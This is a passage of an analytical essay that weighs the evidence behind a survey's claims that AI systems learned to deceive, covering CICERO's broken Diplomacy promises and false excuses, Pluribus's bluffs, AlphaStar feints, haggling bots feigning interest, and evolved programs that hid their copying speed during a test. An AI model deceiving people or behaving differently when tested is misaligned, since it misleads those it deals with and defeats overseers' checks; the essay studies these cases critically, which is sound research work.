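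The reply might still have been correct by luck. CICERO's planner predicted other players' moves, and it may have predicted that Russia would attack. If so, the attack on Russia was pre-emptive, and a change of plan explains it better than a plot does. If not, CICERO broke an agreement and then gave the Russian player a false account of its decision. The transcript alone is not enough to determine which happened.

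A Cambridge researcher named Belfield had pointed out this exchange in 2022, and *AI Deception* refers readers to a video of the game. That game may not have been one of the 40 league games. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a blog post from the day Meta announced CICERO, links to a video of a Diplomacy expert playing against six copies of the system. If that is the same game, the person playing Russia knew that a machine was playing Austria.

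### The girlfriend

The last case is probably the least important. CICERO's infrastructure went down for ten minutes during a game. When it came back, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO answered, "I am on the phone with my gf".

The preprint calls this a bald-faced lie. A lie requires a speaker who believes the statement is false, and there is no sign that CICERO had a true answer available. Its language model received the number of seconds since the last message, so it could perhaps detect a gap, but its input included nothing about a server failure. A person in its training data might well have been on the phone when asked the same question. AI researchers usually call this kind of invention a hallucination, and Meta's list of blocked phrases didn't catch this one.

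Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped CICERO by making it seem human, and so more trustworthy. That is plausible, because in Meta's earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the machine so that they could attack it. But CICERO's planner dealt only with moves on the board and had no plan to pose as a person with a partner.

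Meta was also partly responsible for the false impression. The researchers chose not to tell opponents in the league that they were playing an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they wanted to see how well CICERO could pass as a human, and that they expected players who knew to be biased for or against cooperating with it. Both reasons make sense for an experiment. The researchers also worried that an unnatural rhythm of messages might give CICERO away, which was one of several things they considered in deciding when it should write. They told the participants afterwards, asked for consent to publish the conversations, and offered a way to contact the team.

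So the players' main false belief, that a person was playing France or Austria, existed before CICERO sent any messages. The girlfriend message helped sustain that belief. If the league had told players which account was a machine, the message would have fooled nobody. The players might also have been warier of CICERO's promises, since they would have had less reason to assume that it felt bound by them as a person might.

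### What changed before publication

The survey's account of the North Sea plot changed between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, CICERO promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, but in *Patterns*, it promised to support England's move from the North Sea to Belgium. The second promise is more incriminating because it encouraged England to leave the place that CICERO and Germany had agreed to invade.

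The journal version is better to rely on than the preprint because it adds what CICERO did at the end of the turn, so readers can compare the promise with the order. Its supplement also contains two more examples of what the survey calls premeditated deception. But the correction suggests that Diplomacy transcripts are easy to misread, even for people studying them closely.

By then the first version had already reached the public. A 2023 article in The Conversation by the same researchers says that CICERO promised to defend England and that it approached Germany "with a plan to trick England". That goes a little further than the preprint, which says that CICERO conspired with Germany but does not clearly say whose idea it was.

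Some of the wording is milder in the journal version than in the preprint. In the survey's opening summary of the evidence, "outright falsehoods" replaced "bald-faced lies", although the text still refers to the girlfriend message as a lie. The preprint said CICERO beats human experts, while the journal version says only that it excelled relative to human players. The central claims stayed the same, including the argument that CICERO could not have changed its mind about England.

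Another change to the survey's definition of deception makes the girlfriend message harder to classify. The preprint listed imitating text as one thing a system might be doing instead of pursuing accuracy. The journal version replaced this with "other strategic goals". Imitation is easily the best explanation of the girlfriend message, so the message fits the preprint's definition better than the journal version's.

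### What a few examples can prove

The survey's examples prove that CICERO made agreements with people and then worked against them, and that it told at least one person something plainly untrue about itself. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a system never does something. Anyone who had believed Meta's video and thought that CICERO was "fundamentally honest" therefore had reason to reconsider.

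Mike Lewis made the more careful statement that CICERO's messages matched its current plans but that it sometimes changed those plans. This is harder to refute from transcripts. The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia are both compatible with it, and only the North Sea plot, of the four cases, is hard to reconcile with it.

Park and colleagues also claim that CICERO deceived players habitually. Their preprint calls it "an expert liar", and in a summary for the forum LessWrong, Park, Goldstein and colleagues write that it learned to "systematically deceive other players". A handful of examples cannot support this, because they looked for deception and published what they found. They do not say how many promises CICERO made in the games they read, or how many it kept.

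The examples are also not fully independent, because the North Sea plot and the demilitarised zone come from one game, with the same victim and accomplice. CICERO, playing France, won that game easily, with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. The preprint says that repeated deception helped it win, but France had to attack its neighbours at some point to conquer that much of the board, and nobody knows how CICERO would have done by keeping its word. The accomplice, Germany, was a human player who had agreed to the same attack on England.

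Searching for contradictions will also turn up plain mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO's language model frequently contradicted what it had told other players, which was one of the reasons they needed filters. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy* reproduces an exchange in which CICERO asks Italy to move to Venice and then contradicts its own request, for no obvious advantage. If a similar contradiction came just before an attack, a reader could easily mistake it for deliberate deception.

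Even a clear mismatch between words and orders does not establish the player's motive. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that a player can break a commitment through an honest mistake, or can falsely claim to have typed the wrong order. They add that some lies break no commitment, and the girlfriend message is one of these. Comparing promises with orders would therefore miss some deception and count some accidents as deception.

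The survey's definition requires deception to be systematic, but the journal version of *AI Deception* acknowledges that this word is subjective and that the definition serves more as a guide than as a standard that can be applied consistently. Readers therefore can't tell how much deception is enough to meet it. To judge whether CICERO was unusually deceptive, someone would have to go through whole games, count the promises it kept and broke, and do the same for the human players. The survey's examples could have come from a player who breaks five promises in a hundred or from one who breaks fifty, though the first would be a much more reliable ally.

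## How often did CICERO break its word, and did that help it win?

CICERO broke explicit promises about its moves less often than the people it played against, at least as a share of messages sent. This is the main finding on honesty from the independent study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, published a month after the headlines. Their measure misses a good deal, including some tricks that seem to have worked well for CICERO. But most of the evidence suggests that CICERO won by choosing better moves, not by lying.

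The study covered 24 games. Each had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each turn allowed ten minutes of negotiation, twice as long as in Meta's league. CICERO wrote 20,270 of the 27,665 messages sent.

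Unlike Meta's opponents in 2022, these players knew they would face a machine. During the game they guessed which of the other powers it controlled, and they were fairly good at this. Their average score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, where 1 means that a player spotted every machine and accused no human. Players also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and recorded whether they thought each message they received was a lie.

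### Turning messages into moves

To check promises automatically, the researchers needed a program that could work out which moves a player had promised in a message. They used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom in a sentence. Annotators translated 8,878 pieces of human Diplomacy conversation into this notation, and the researchers trained the program on these examples. About half of the pieces contained no move. Only 598 gave full details, because players rely on the map to make clear which unit they mean. The trained program's output scored 66.6 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators.

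The researchers then compared the moves in each message with the sender's orders. Player i has broken a commitment to player j if

a(i→j) ∉ A(i)

where a(i→j) is an action that i told j it would take, and A(i) is the set of orders i gave at the end of the turn. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a commitment. If Germany agrees to move to Sweden and then attacks Norway, it has broken one.

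This definition ignores why a player changed plans. A player who meant a promise, but then had to defend against France instead and told nobody, has still broken it. So Meta's explanation that CICERO sometimes changed its mind would not have improved CICERO's figures.

### Broken promises and suspected lies

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Recipient suspected a lie | Sender admitted a lie |
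|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to people | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 1,005 (14.4%) | – |
| People to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | – | 273 (5.3%) |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 162 (7.1%) | 45 (2.0%) |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | – | – |

People suspected CICERO of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, although it broke fewer commitments per message. Their suspicions were unreliable. People admitted that 45 of their messages to other people were lies, and the recipients caught five of them. Experts also read 1,868 messages that people had received, and found five lies among the 289 that the recipients had suspected and seven among the rest.

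The last column differs from the published percentages. Wongkamjan and colleagues give 3.7% for lies to CICERO and 0.6% for lies to people, but they divide both counts by all the messages people sent. If each count is divided by the messages sent to that kind of recipient, people lied to CICERO two to three times as often as to each other, rather than six times. The researchers suggest that players expected CICERO not to hold grudges, which was reasonable because past conversations had little effect on its planning.

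The rates for broken commitments are shares of all messages, many of which contain no promise, so a rate of 0.76% doesn't mean that CICERO kept more than 99% of its promises. The study doesn't report how many promises each side made.

CICERO's rate also looks better because it wrote more than the people did. In conversations between CICERO and people, the detector found almost as many broken commitments by CICERO (53) as by the people (63). Both counts cover the same pairs of players in the same games, and a difference of ten could easily be chance.

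### How reliable the detector was

Experts checked 4,792 messages to test the detector. It had flagged 39 of them, 20 correctly, and had missed eight real cases. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 20 out of 39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 20 out of 28, or 0.71.

If these figures hold for CICERO's messages to people, about 27 of the 53 detections were real (53 × 0.51). Those 27 would be 71% of the true total, or about 38 broken commitments in 0.55% of messages. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 28 real cases, and a total of anywhere from about 30 to 50 would be plausible.

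Applying the same correction to the human players lowers their rates in proportion, to about 0.9% towards CICERO and 1.1% towards each other. But the detector's precision probably differed between senders. False alarms come from honest messages, so they should make up a larger share of the flags for a sender who breaks fewer promises. If the detector instead wrongly flagged the same share of everyone's honest messages, about 0.4%, CICERO's rate would fall to about 0.5%, while the human rates would stay close to 1.2% and 1.6%. In the conversations between CICERO and people, this would mean about 36 broken commitments by CICERO and 60 by the people, a clearer difference than in the raw counts.

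Even this comparison assumes that the detector interpreted messages from CICERO and people equally accurately. It was trained on human conversation, and it sometimes produced impossible moves when a player replied with just "Sure" or "Yes, I agree". In one case, Italy agreed to retreat if it was forced out of Serbia, and the detector recorded a promise to move to Serbia. Whoever wrote more replies like these would have had more false alarms. The detector also looked back only one message, and the researchers say it could not follow the long discussions that people have. That probably hid more broken promises by people than by CICERO. The study gives no separate error rates for the two, so its ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

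### What the detector missed

The detector looked only for moves, so it missed promises about relationships. In one exchange, CICERO, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to a human Italy. Italy agreed to work against Austria but was deceiving Turkey, and the detector found nothing because Italy had not named a move. It also missed Germany's breach of an agreement, made over several messages, to keep its border with France clear. Germany then moved into the Ruhr.

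Lies of this kind are common. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, sorted the 842 lies that players had admitted to in twelve earlier human games. Only 286 were about moves. Others were false excuses, pretended loyalty or attempts to hide information.

The follow-up also tested a new detector, which used CICERO's estimates of how strong a position is. For each proposal, it calculated how attractive the offer would be if the sender kept to it, how much the recipient would lose if the sender didn't, and how much the sender would gain from being believed. Among 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it caught 19 lies and wrongly flagged one other message. Two-thirds of the lies it missed contained no explicit move. The method is much more precise than the 2024 detector, but the researchers used it to study human lies and did not produce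 a new rate for CICERO. Park and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to either study.

Broken promises and deliberate lies overlapped very little, even for people. In a sample from four of the 2024 games, players had marked 75 of their messages as lies, and experts agreed about only three. The experts also picked out 13 messages that the senders had not marked as lies. Some of these were promises the sender had apparently meant, so human players changed their minds too. For example, a human playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved there.

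For CICERO, the detector's most serious omission is probably promises about later turns, because it compared messages with the orders for a single turn. CICERO's longer-term promises had the least planning behind them, so it may have broken its word noticeably more often than the 0.55% figure suggests.

CICERO could also mislead people without promising anything. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour. In one, Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop CICERO, recalls that it would stop writing to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something else they would dislike. Its honest messages would have given the plan away, so the filter for strategically poor messages rejected them all. But as Meta described it, that filter never rejected every candidate message, so the other filters may have contributed.

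On the next turn, CICERO would quite often apologise, saying it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. This was presumably false, because CICERO recalculated its plan whenever a message arrived. Zijlstra thinks it picked up the excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. The excuse "worked surprisingly well" as long as CICERO did not repeat it to the same player. The victims often forgave the move and kept cooperating, which left CICERO better off than if they had turned against it. Neither the silence nor the excuse would count as a broken commitment.

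### Did CICERO win because of its lies?

Zijlstra's account is the best evidence that saying false things helped CICERO, but it includes no figures. To support the news reports that CICERO did better by lying, someone would need to show that it would have won less often if it had been honest. The obvious experiment would compare how CICERO and a version forced to keep its promises perform in games against people. None of the studies described here ran that experiment, so the evidence is indirect.

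CICERO won 20 of the 24 games in the 2024 study. It held about four of the seven seats in a typical game, so its copies would have won about 14 games even if all the players had been equally good. CICERO also finished with more supply centres than people did, on average, in all seven countries. As Austria it averaged 7.9 centres to their 1.0, but as Italy only 4.1 to 3.9.

CICERO did this against people who knew a machine was playing, could usually identify it, and suspected one in seven of its messages. If its success had depended on being believed, it should have done much worse.

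CICERO was also less persuasive than the human players. Before each negotiation, people entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers recorded CICERO's plans. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the other player adopted a suggested move that had not been in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while CICERO succeeded in 10.9%. Some of this gap may be because players distrusted CICERO when they knew it was a machine, so it could have been more persuasive in Meta's league.

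Jonathan May, one of the study's authors, attributed CICERO's success to its knowledge of which moves to make. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), a University of Southern California article, reports that May called what CICERO said during a game "garbage" and said it did not reflect what CICERO was doing. That goes too far, because the detector should have found many more broken commitments if CICERO's messages had been unrelated to its moves. Still, messages that May found so unconvincing seem unlikely to have been the main reason for its wins.

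The researchers tested the value of conversation more directly by having CICERO play 180 games against itself. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. Those three used ordinary language in 60 games, sent only information about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. Sending information about moves worked best, but it added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8.

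This shows that CICERO could beat copies of itself without saying anything useful, but it is much weaker evidence about games with people. The listeners in these games were also CICERO, which seldom changed its moves in response to messages. In the games with people, its copies persuaded each other in only 7.0% of attempts. A human ally might cooperate for years after a friendly conversation, or refuse to after an insult, and self-play would show neither effect. The experiment also varied how much CICERO could say, not whether it was honest.

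Conversation does seem to matter in games between people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used these tactics tended to gain more supply centres, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. Winners also used them more than losers with the same number of centres. The tactics may not have caused these gains, since a player with good prospects may attract more conversation. Lying was not one of the tactics, so the results don't show whether deception helps.

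Another study, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024), gave 41 players CICERO's advice over 12 games. Each turn, players were randomly assigned to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. They did best with both and slightly better than average with moves alone, but message advice alone was associated with worse results. CICERO's messages may therefore have had some value when they accompanied its moves, but this is a weak test because players accepted only about 4% of the suggested messages.

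The format of CICERO's games probably helped it as well. *On the Diplomacy AI*, a 2022 commentary, points out that a machine can hold detailed conversations with six players at once, which a person with five minutes per turn cannot. It also credits CICERO with continuing to talk to players it was about to attack, whereas people tend to go quiet and give themselves away. Zijlstra remembers the opposite and is probably more reliable, because the commentary relied largely on a single game against six copies of CICERO.

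Finally, Meta had already built a system, Diplodocus, that did about as well in a version of Diplomacy without messages, so its result could not have depended on anything it said. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that one version of Diplodocus averaged a score of 27% over 50 games, each against six people, and ranked first among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. CICERO averaged 25.8% in its own league, but the scores are not directly comparable because the two events had different players and rules.

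Diplodocus could still mislead people through its moves. Dharna and colleagues include Zijlstra's recollection of playing Austria while Diplodocus played neighbouring Italy. Diplodocus repeatedly ordered its units to support Austrian ones when this had no tactical purpose, which Zijlstra took as an offer to work together. After Zijlstra began cooperating and left Austria a little exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

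## Are poker bluffs, feints and haggling tricks learned deception?

Diplodocus misled a human ally without sending a message, and several of the survey's other examples also involve actions rather than statements. Park and colleagues list a poker program that bluffs, a StarCraft program that they say feints, negotiating programs that pretended to want worthless items, and evolved programs that "played dead" during a test.

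The poker, StarCraft and negotiation programs broke no rules, and their designers had trained them to win or score well. Only the evolved programs clearly defeated their designer's purpose, and they were probably the simplest of the four kinds of program.

### How a poker program came to bluff

Pluribus plays no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players hold hidden cards and can bet any amount up to their whole stack. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built it at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook AI Research, reported in their 2019 paper *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it played 10,000 hands over 12 days against a changing group of five professionals. It won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands, with a standard error of 25 (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). The exact margin is uncertain, but this is a very high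 win rate against players of that standard.

The preprint of *AI Deception* mistakenly calls Pluribus the first system to reach superhuman performance in "heads-up" no-limit hold'em. Heads-up poker has two players, and Pluribus played at tables of six. Libratus, an earlier program by Brown and Sandholm, had already beaten top professionals at the two-player game in 2017.

Nobody showed Pluribus any human games or told it to bluff. It began by playing at random against copies of itself and improved by repeating a simple procedure:

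1. The program plays out a simulated hand, with every copy using its current strategy.
2. It goes back over one player's decisions and calculates how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It can do this because it knows how all the copies play.
3. It adds the difference to a running total for that alternative, which the researchers call its counterfactual regret.
4. In later hands, that player chooses the actions with higher totals more often.

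This procedure is enough to produce bluffing. Suppose the copies have learned to fold to large bets, because large bets usually come from strong hands. When the program reviews a hand in which it held worthless cards, it finds that a large bet would have won the pot. The total for betting goes up, and the program starts to bluff. Once bluffs are common, the copies do better by calling, and the total for bluffing falls again.

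Training took eight days on a single server. During a game, Pluribus refined the resulting strategy by calculating what it would do with every hand it might hold at that point, then played the action for the hand it actually had. Brown and Sandholm explain that if a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents can always fold in response.

The designers wanted this behaviour. When Facebook AI announced Pluribus, it said that success in poker "requires bluffing". Carnegie Mellon University promoted the system with a clip of it setting a trap for professionals. Brown told Popular Science for *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that the program was "focused on playing a strategy that's unpredictable".

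### The arithmetic of a bluff

A game with a single bet shows how often a player should bluff. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips. The first player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the second player has something in between. The first player can bet 100 or check. If the first player checks, the players compare hands and the better one wins the pot. If the first player bets, the second can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

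Call the pot P, the bet B, and the share of the first player's bets that are bluffs q. By calling, the second player wins P + B if the bet is a bluff and loses B if it is not. Folding wins and loses nothing more. The two choices are equally good when

q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, which gives q = B/(P + 2B)

With a pot of 100 chips and a bet of 100, a third of the bets (100/300) should be bluffs. If only a fifth were bluffs, a call would lose 40 chips on average, so the second player should always fold. If half were bluffs, a call would gain 50 on average, so the second player should always call.

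The second player's calling rate, c, comes from the same kind of reasoning. A bluff wins P when the second player folds and loses B when the second player calls, whereas checking a worthless hand earns nothing. The first player has no reason to prefer either one when

(1 − c)P = cB, which gives c = P/(P + B)

Here c is 100/200, so the second player should call half the time. The first player could profit by bluffing with every worthless hand if the second player called less often, and should stop bluffing if the second player called more often.

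At these rates the bluffs break even on average, because half of them win 100 chips and half lose 100. They are useful because they make the strong hands more profitable. A strong hand that the opponent calls half the time wins 150 chips on average, compared with 100 if the opponent always folds.

Suppose the first player plays this game 100 times and holds the unbeatable hand in 50 of them. A player who never bluffs will win 5,000 chips from an opponent who has noticed and folds to every bet. A player who also bets 25 of the 50 worthless hands will win 7,500. If the opponent always folds, the first player wins 75 pots of 100 chips. If the opponent always calls, the first player wins 200 chips, including the pot, on each of the 50 strong hands and loses 100 on each of the 25 bluffs. The total is 7,500 either way, so the first player could announce the bluffing rate in advance and lose nothing.

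Real hold'em is much more complicated, with several rounds of betting and hands that get better or worse as new cards appear. As in Diplomacy, self-play with this many players isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Brown and Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus by its results. But the basic trade-off between bluffing too much and too little is the same.

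### Does a bluff create a false belief?

Before the first player acts in the example, the chance that they have a strong hand is 50%. After a bet, it rises to two-thirds, because 50 of the 75 bets come from strong hands. After a check, the hand is certain to be worthless. A second player who knows the bluffing rate can work out these odds and guess the hand correctly 75% of the time instead of 50%. So the second player learns something from the bets, though less than if the first player never bluffed.

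In a single hand, however, a bluff can mislead. When the first player bluffs, the opponent's estimated chance that the hand is strong rises from 50% to 67%, although the hand is worthless. The player chose to bet when a check would have revealed the truth.

Economists who study communication disagree about whether this is deception. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, counts an action as deceptive if another available action would have left the other party with beliefs closer to the truth. One of his examples has the same structure as the poker bet. A sender always gives a certain signal in one situation and sometimes gives it in another. The signal is deceptive in the second situation, even though the receiver interprets it as accurately as anyone could. By this standard, every bluff in the poker example is deceptive.

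Sobel contrasts this with the view of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who take deception to mean creating and exploiting false beliefs. They call a belief false only if it conflicts with what the receiver should conclude from the other player's strategy. They write that such beliefs are "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis", because in equilibrium all players interpret each other's strategies correctly. On this view, bluffing at the equilibrium rate is not deception.

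Neither side needs to call a bluff a lie. For Sobel, a lie requires a message with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false. A bet of 100 chips has no accepted meaning, but CICERO's "I'll support you" does.

The survey's definition does not settle whether bluffing is deception, because "systematic inducement of false beliefs" could refer to single hands or to the overall pattern. If a wrong impression in a single hand is enough, Pluribus deceives people regularly, but so does every competent poker player. Sobel finds that this kind of deception typically occurs in any game where one side's gain is the other's loss and a player with private information randomizes their visible moves. Saying that a program has learned to deceive in this sense adds very little to saying that it has learned to play poker. If the beliefs have to be wrong on average, a perfectly balanced bluffer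 does not count as deceptive.

The professionals who faced Pluribus did not know how often it bluffed, so some may have misjudged it in a way that the simple example rules out. But Pluribus's strategy was fixed and did not adjust to how a particular opponent tended to play, so it could not target such mistakes. The professionals could study Pluribus, because each player kept the same alias throughout the 10,000 hands. Its results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days. If it had been winning mainly because people misread its bluffs, its advantage should have shrunk as they learned, although individual professionals may not have played on enough days to learn much.

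Park and colleagues make a stronger case that Pluribus learned to misrepresent the strength of its hand. They cite a video of a hand in which it made a large bet without the best cards and the other players folded. Nobody disputes that it bluffed, and it had no human games to copy. Pluribus is therefore good evidence that a system can learn to mislead through self-play alone when misleading helps it win.

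### Thinner evidence from StarCraft and Werewolf

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. The survey *AI Deception* says that DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to feint, sending forces to an area as a distraction with no intention of attacking there. Its only source is a 2019 Vox article by Kelsey Piper. The survey gives no specific game or position as an example, and no count of the feints.

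The survey then says that these "advanced deceptive capabilities" helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players, citing *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues. The main text of that paper does not mention feints. The 99.8% figure is a ranking. The final version of AlphaStar played 30 online games with each of the three StarCraft races, and its rating put it above 99.8% of ranked players, most of whom it never played.

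The feints and the ranking also belong to different versions of the program. The news article covered the AlphaStar that DeepMind revealed in January 2019, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) later described as "a preliminary version". That version had won ten matches against two professionals in December 2018, according to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* pointed out that AlphaStar lost its one live match, when it could no longer see more of the map at once than its opponent. DeepMind acknowledged that the program's actions might be more precise than a professional's. The wider view and the precision are more obvious explanations for the ten wins than a talent for deception.

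AlphaStar may well still have feinted. Sobel summarises a model by Hendricks and McAfee in which an attacker divides forces between two fronts and a defender sees only an imperfect signal of where they are going. An attacker who always concentrated on the more valuable front would be predictable, so in equilibrium the attacker chooses partly at random and sometimes sends forces to the less valuable one. Bluffing works in much the same way, and a program trained to win could be expected to discover this strategy.

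AlphaStar might also have copied its feints from people. Vinyals and colleagues first trained it to predict what human players did in recorded games, and this alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. They then used reinforcement learning to make it better at beating a league of other AlphaStar programs, some of which they had added to find weaknesses. Throughout this stage, they penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from the human style. Human players feint, so the recordings would have included plenty of examples. "Learned to deceive" could therefore mean that AlphaStar found out for itself that feints work, or that it picked up a common human manoeuvre and kept it because the manoeuvre didn't make it lose.

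Feints are also hard to identify from behavior alone. Troops that advance and then turn back may be feinting, scouting or abandoning a real attack. Researchers can compare CICERO's messages with its planned moves, but AlphaStar's network went straight from its observations to its next action, with no separate plan to check. One possible test would be to replay the same position many times, changing only whether the opponent could see the advancing troops. If AlphaStar advanced only when the opponent could see them, that would be fairly strong evidence of a feint. The survey does not cite such a test.

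The survey's evidence from the party game Werewolf is weaker still. In Werewolf, a few players secretly play killers and have to talk their way out of suspicion. Park and colleagues cite two systems. One learned to play from records of human games, so it imitates players who have to lie under the rules. The other only classifies the persuasive techniques people use and does not manipulate anyone itself.

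### Haggling over books, hats and balls

Meta's 2017 negotiation experiment is a better example, because the researchers themselves said their programs had "learnt to deceive". The lead author, Mike Lewis, later worked on CICERO. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player knew what the items were worth to them, up to a total of 10 points, but not what they were worth to the other player. If they failed to agree, both scored nothing.

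The researchers collected 5,808 of these negotiations between people and trained a model to imitate them. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily, so they tried two ways of making it bargain harder. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model practised against a fixed copy of the imitator and received its score as a reward. In the second, which they called rollouts, the model drafted 10 candidates for each message, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the candidate with the best average score.

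Lewis and colleagues explain how looking ahead could favour deception. The people in the data were generally honest, so the imitator would assign a low probability to a deceptive message. But if one appeared among the 10 candidates and the simulated partner tended to concede after it, the program would send it anyway.

The researchers report "numerous cases" in which their programs showed interest in an item that was worth nothing to them and later gave it up as a supposed compromise. In the one example they print, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the program, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. The program opened by offering the ball in exchange for everything else. When the human partner refused, it said that it needed the hats and the partner could have the rest. The partner accepted and scored 6 points, while the program got the full 10.

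This is a standard haggling trick, and it probably did mislead the partner, who could easily have thought the program was giving something up. But the program never said it valued the books. It made a greedy opening offer and then asked for less. The partner was not entirely straightforward either, turning down the first offer by saying the ball would not give them anything, although it was worth 2 points to them.

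Lewis and colleagues do not say how often the trick occurred, or whether the imitator and the people in the data used it less. They knew what every item was worth to every player, so they could have counted how often each version demanded worthless items in its opening message. Comparing those counts would have shown whether reinforcement learning and rollouts made the trick more common. Without that comparison, we know that the programs used the trick repeatedly, but not whether they had learned to use it more than the people they imitated.

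It is also unclear whether the trick helped. The table gives average scores out of 10 against human partners, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Program | Program's score | Human partner's score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

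The program that combined both methods, which produced the printed example, outscored its human partners. When it reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to the partner's 7.1. But so many people walked away without a deal that its overall score was no better than the plain imitator's. The researchers attributed the failures to aggressive tactics in general, such as repeating the same demand in different words. These results do not isolate the effect of feigned interest.

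Another misleading habit of the same program was to begin a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that these phrases usually came at the end of a negotiation in the human data, so the program predicted that an offer beginning with one would succeed. Training for a higher score may have produced both habits in much the same way. Their paper classifies the earlier habit as deception and this one as a failure of coherence, mainly, it seems, because only the earlier one resembles a clever human tactic.

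Lewis and colleagues say that deceit requires a guess about what the other person believes, but their program had no explicit means of making one. It predicted what the partner would write next from the conversation so far and the program's own values for the items. A good enough prediction of someone's words can serve some of the same purposes as a guess about their beliefs, but the paper reports no test of whether the program had formed such a guess.

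Meta's researchers announced in the introduction to their paper that the system had learned to deceive, and presented this as evidence of sophisticated negotiation, though *AI Deception* says they "admitted" it. They had not set out to build a deceptive program, but they were clearly pleased with the result. They also misled the participants by telling them they were negotiating with other people.

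### The programs that played dead

The survey's last case of this kind comes from digital evolution. In these experiments, programs copy themselves with random changes, and the variants that copy themselves most successfully take over. Lehman and colleagues collected stories from the field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) by writing to researchers' mailing lists. Most had circulated only by word of mouth. They are first-hand accounts from specialists, but they are anecdotes, not controlled studies.

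Park and colleagues retell a story in which a test was supposed to remove any program variant that copied itself too fast. The programs evolved to hide their speed during the test and kept copying quickly the rest of the time.

This could happen without any program understanding the test. A variant that always copied quickly would fail the test and disappear. One that always copied slowly would pass, but faster rivals would crowd it out. A variant that copied slowly in the test and quickly elsewhere would pass and then multiply. It would need only a detectable difference between the test and normal conditions, and a chance mutation that tied its copying speed to that difference. Selection would then spread that mutation, much as it can produce insects that lie still when a predator touches them.

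*AI Deception* calls the programs "AI agents" and the check a "safety test", and compares the case to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. The comparison is reasonable as to the result, since both tests missed what happened in normal use. But people at Volkswagen knew what the test was for and decided to cheat it. The terms "AI agents" and "safety test" would also suggest to a reader in 2024 something like a chatbot outwitting its examiners, when these were self-copying programs and the test measured how fast they copied.

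Even so, the surviving fast copiers fit the survey's definition better than Pluribus does. An opponent who understands Pluribus's strategy will have the right odds on average, but a researcher who trusted the replication test would have been wrong about the fast copiers every time, and always in the same direction. The example gives developers a practical reason not to rely on a single test that a system can distinguish from normal use.

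| System | Behaviour | Do the rules allow it? | Did the designers want it? | Does it model another's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus | Bets on weak hands as well as strong ones | Yes | Yes | Partly: it tracks how likely its own play makes each hand it could hold, but not what a particular opponent thinks |
| AlphaStar | Feints, according to one news article | Yes | They wanted it to win; no sign that they sought feints | Unknown; it has no separate part for this |
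| 2017 negotiation programs | Demand worthless items, then concede them | Yes | Not planned, but welcomed | Not explicitly; they predict the partner's words |
| Digital organisms | Copy themselves slowly only during a test | No rules, only a test | No | Nothing suggests it |

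## How did the survey become a story about AI learning to lie?

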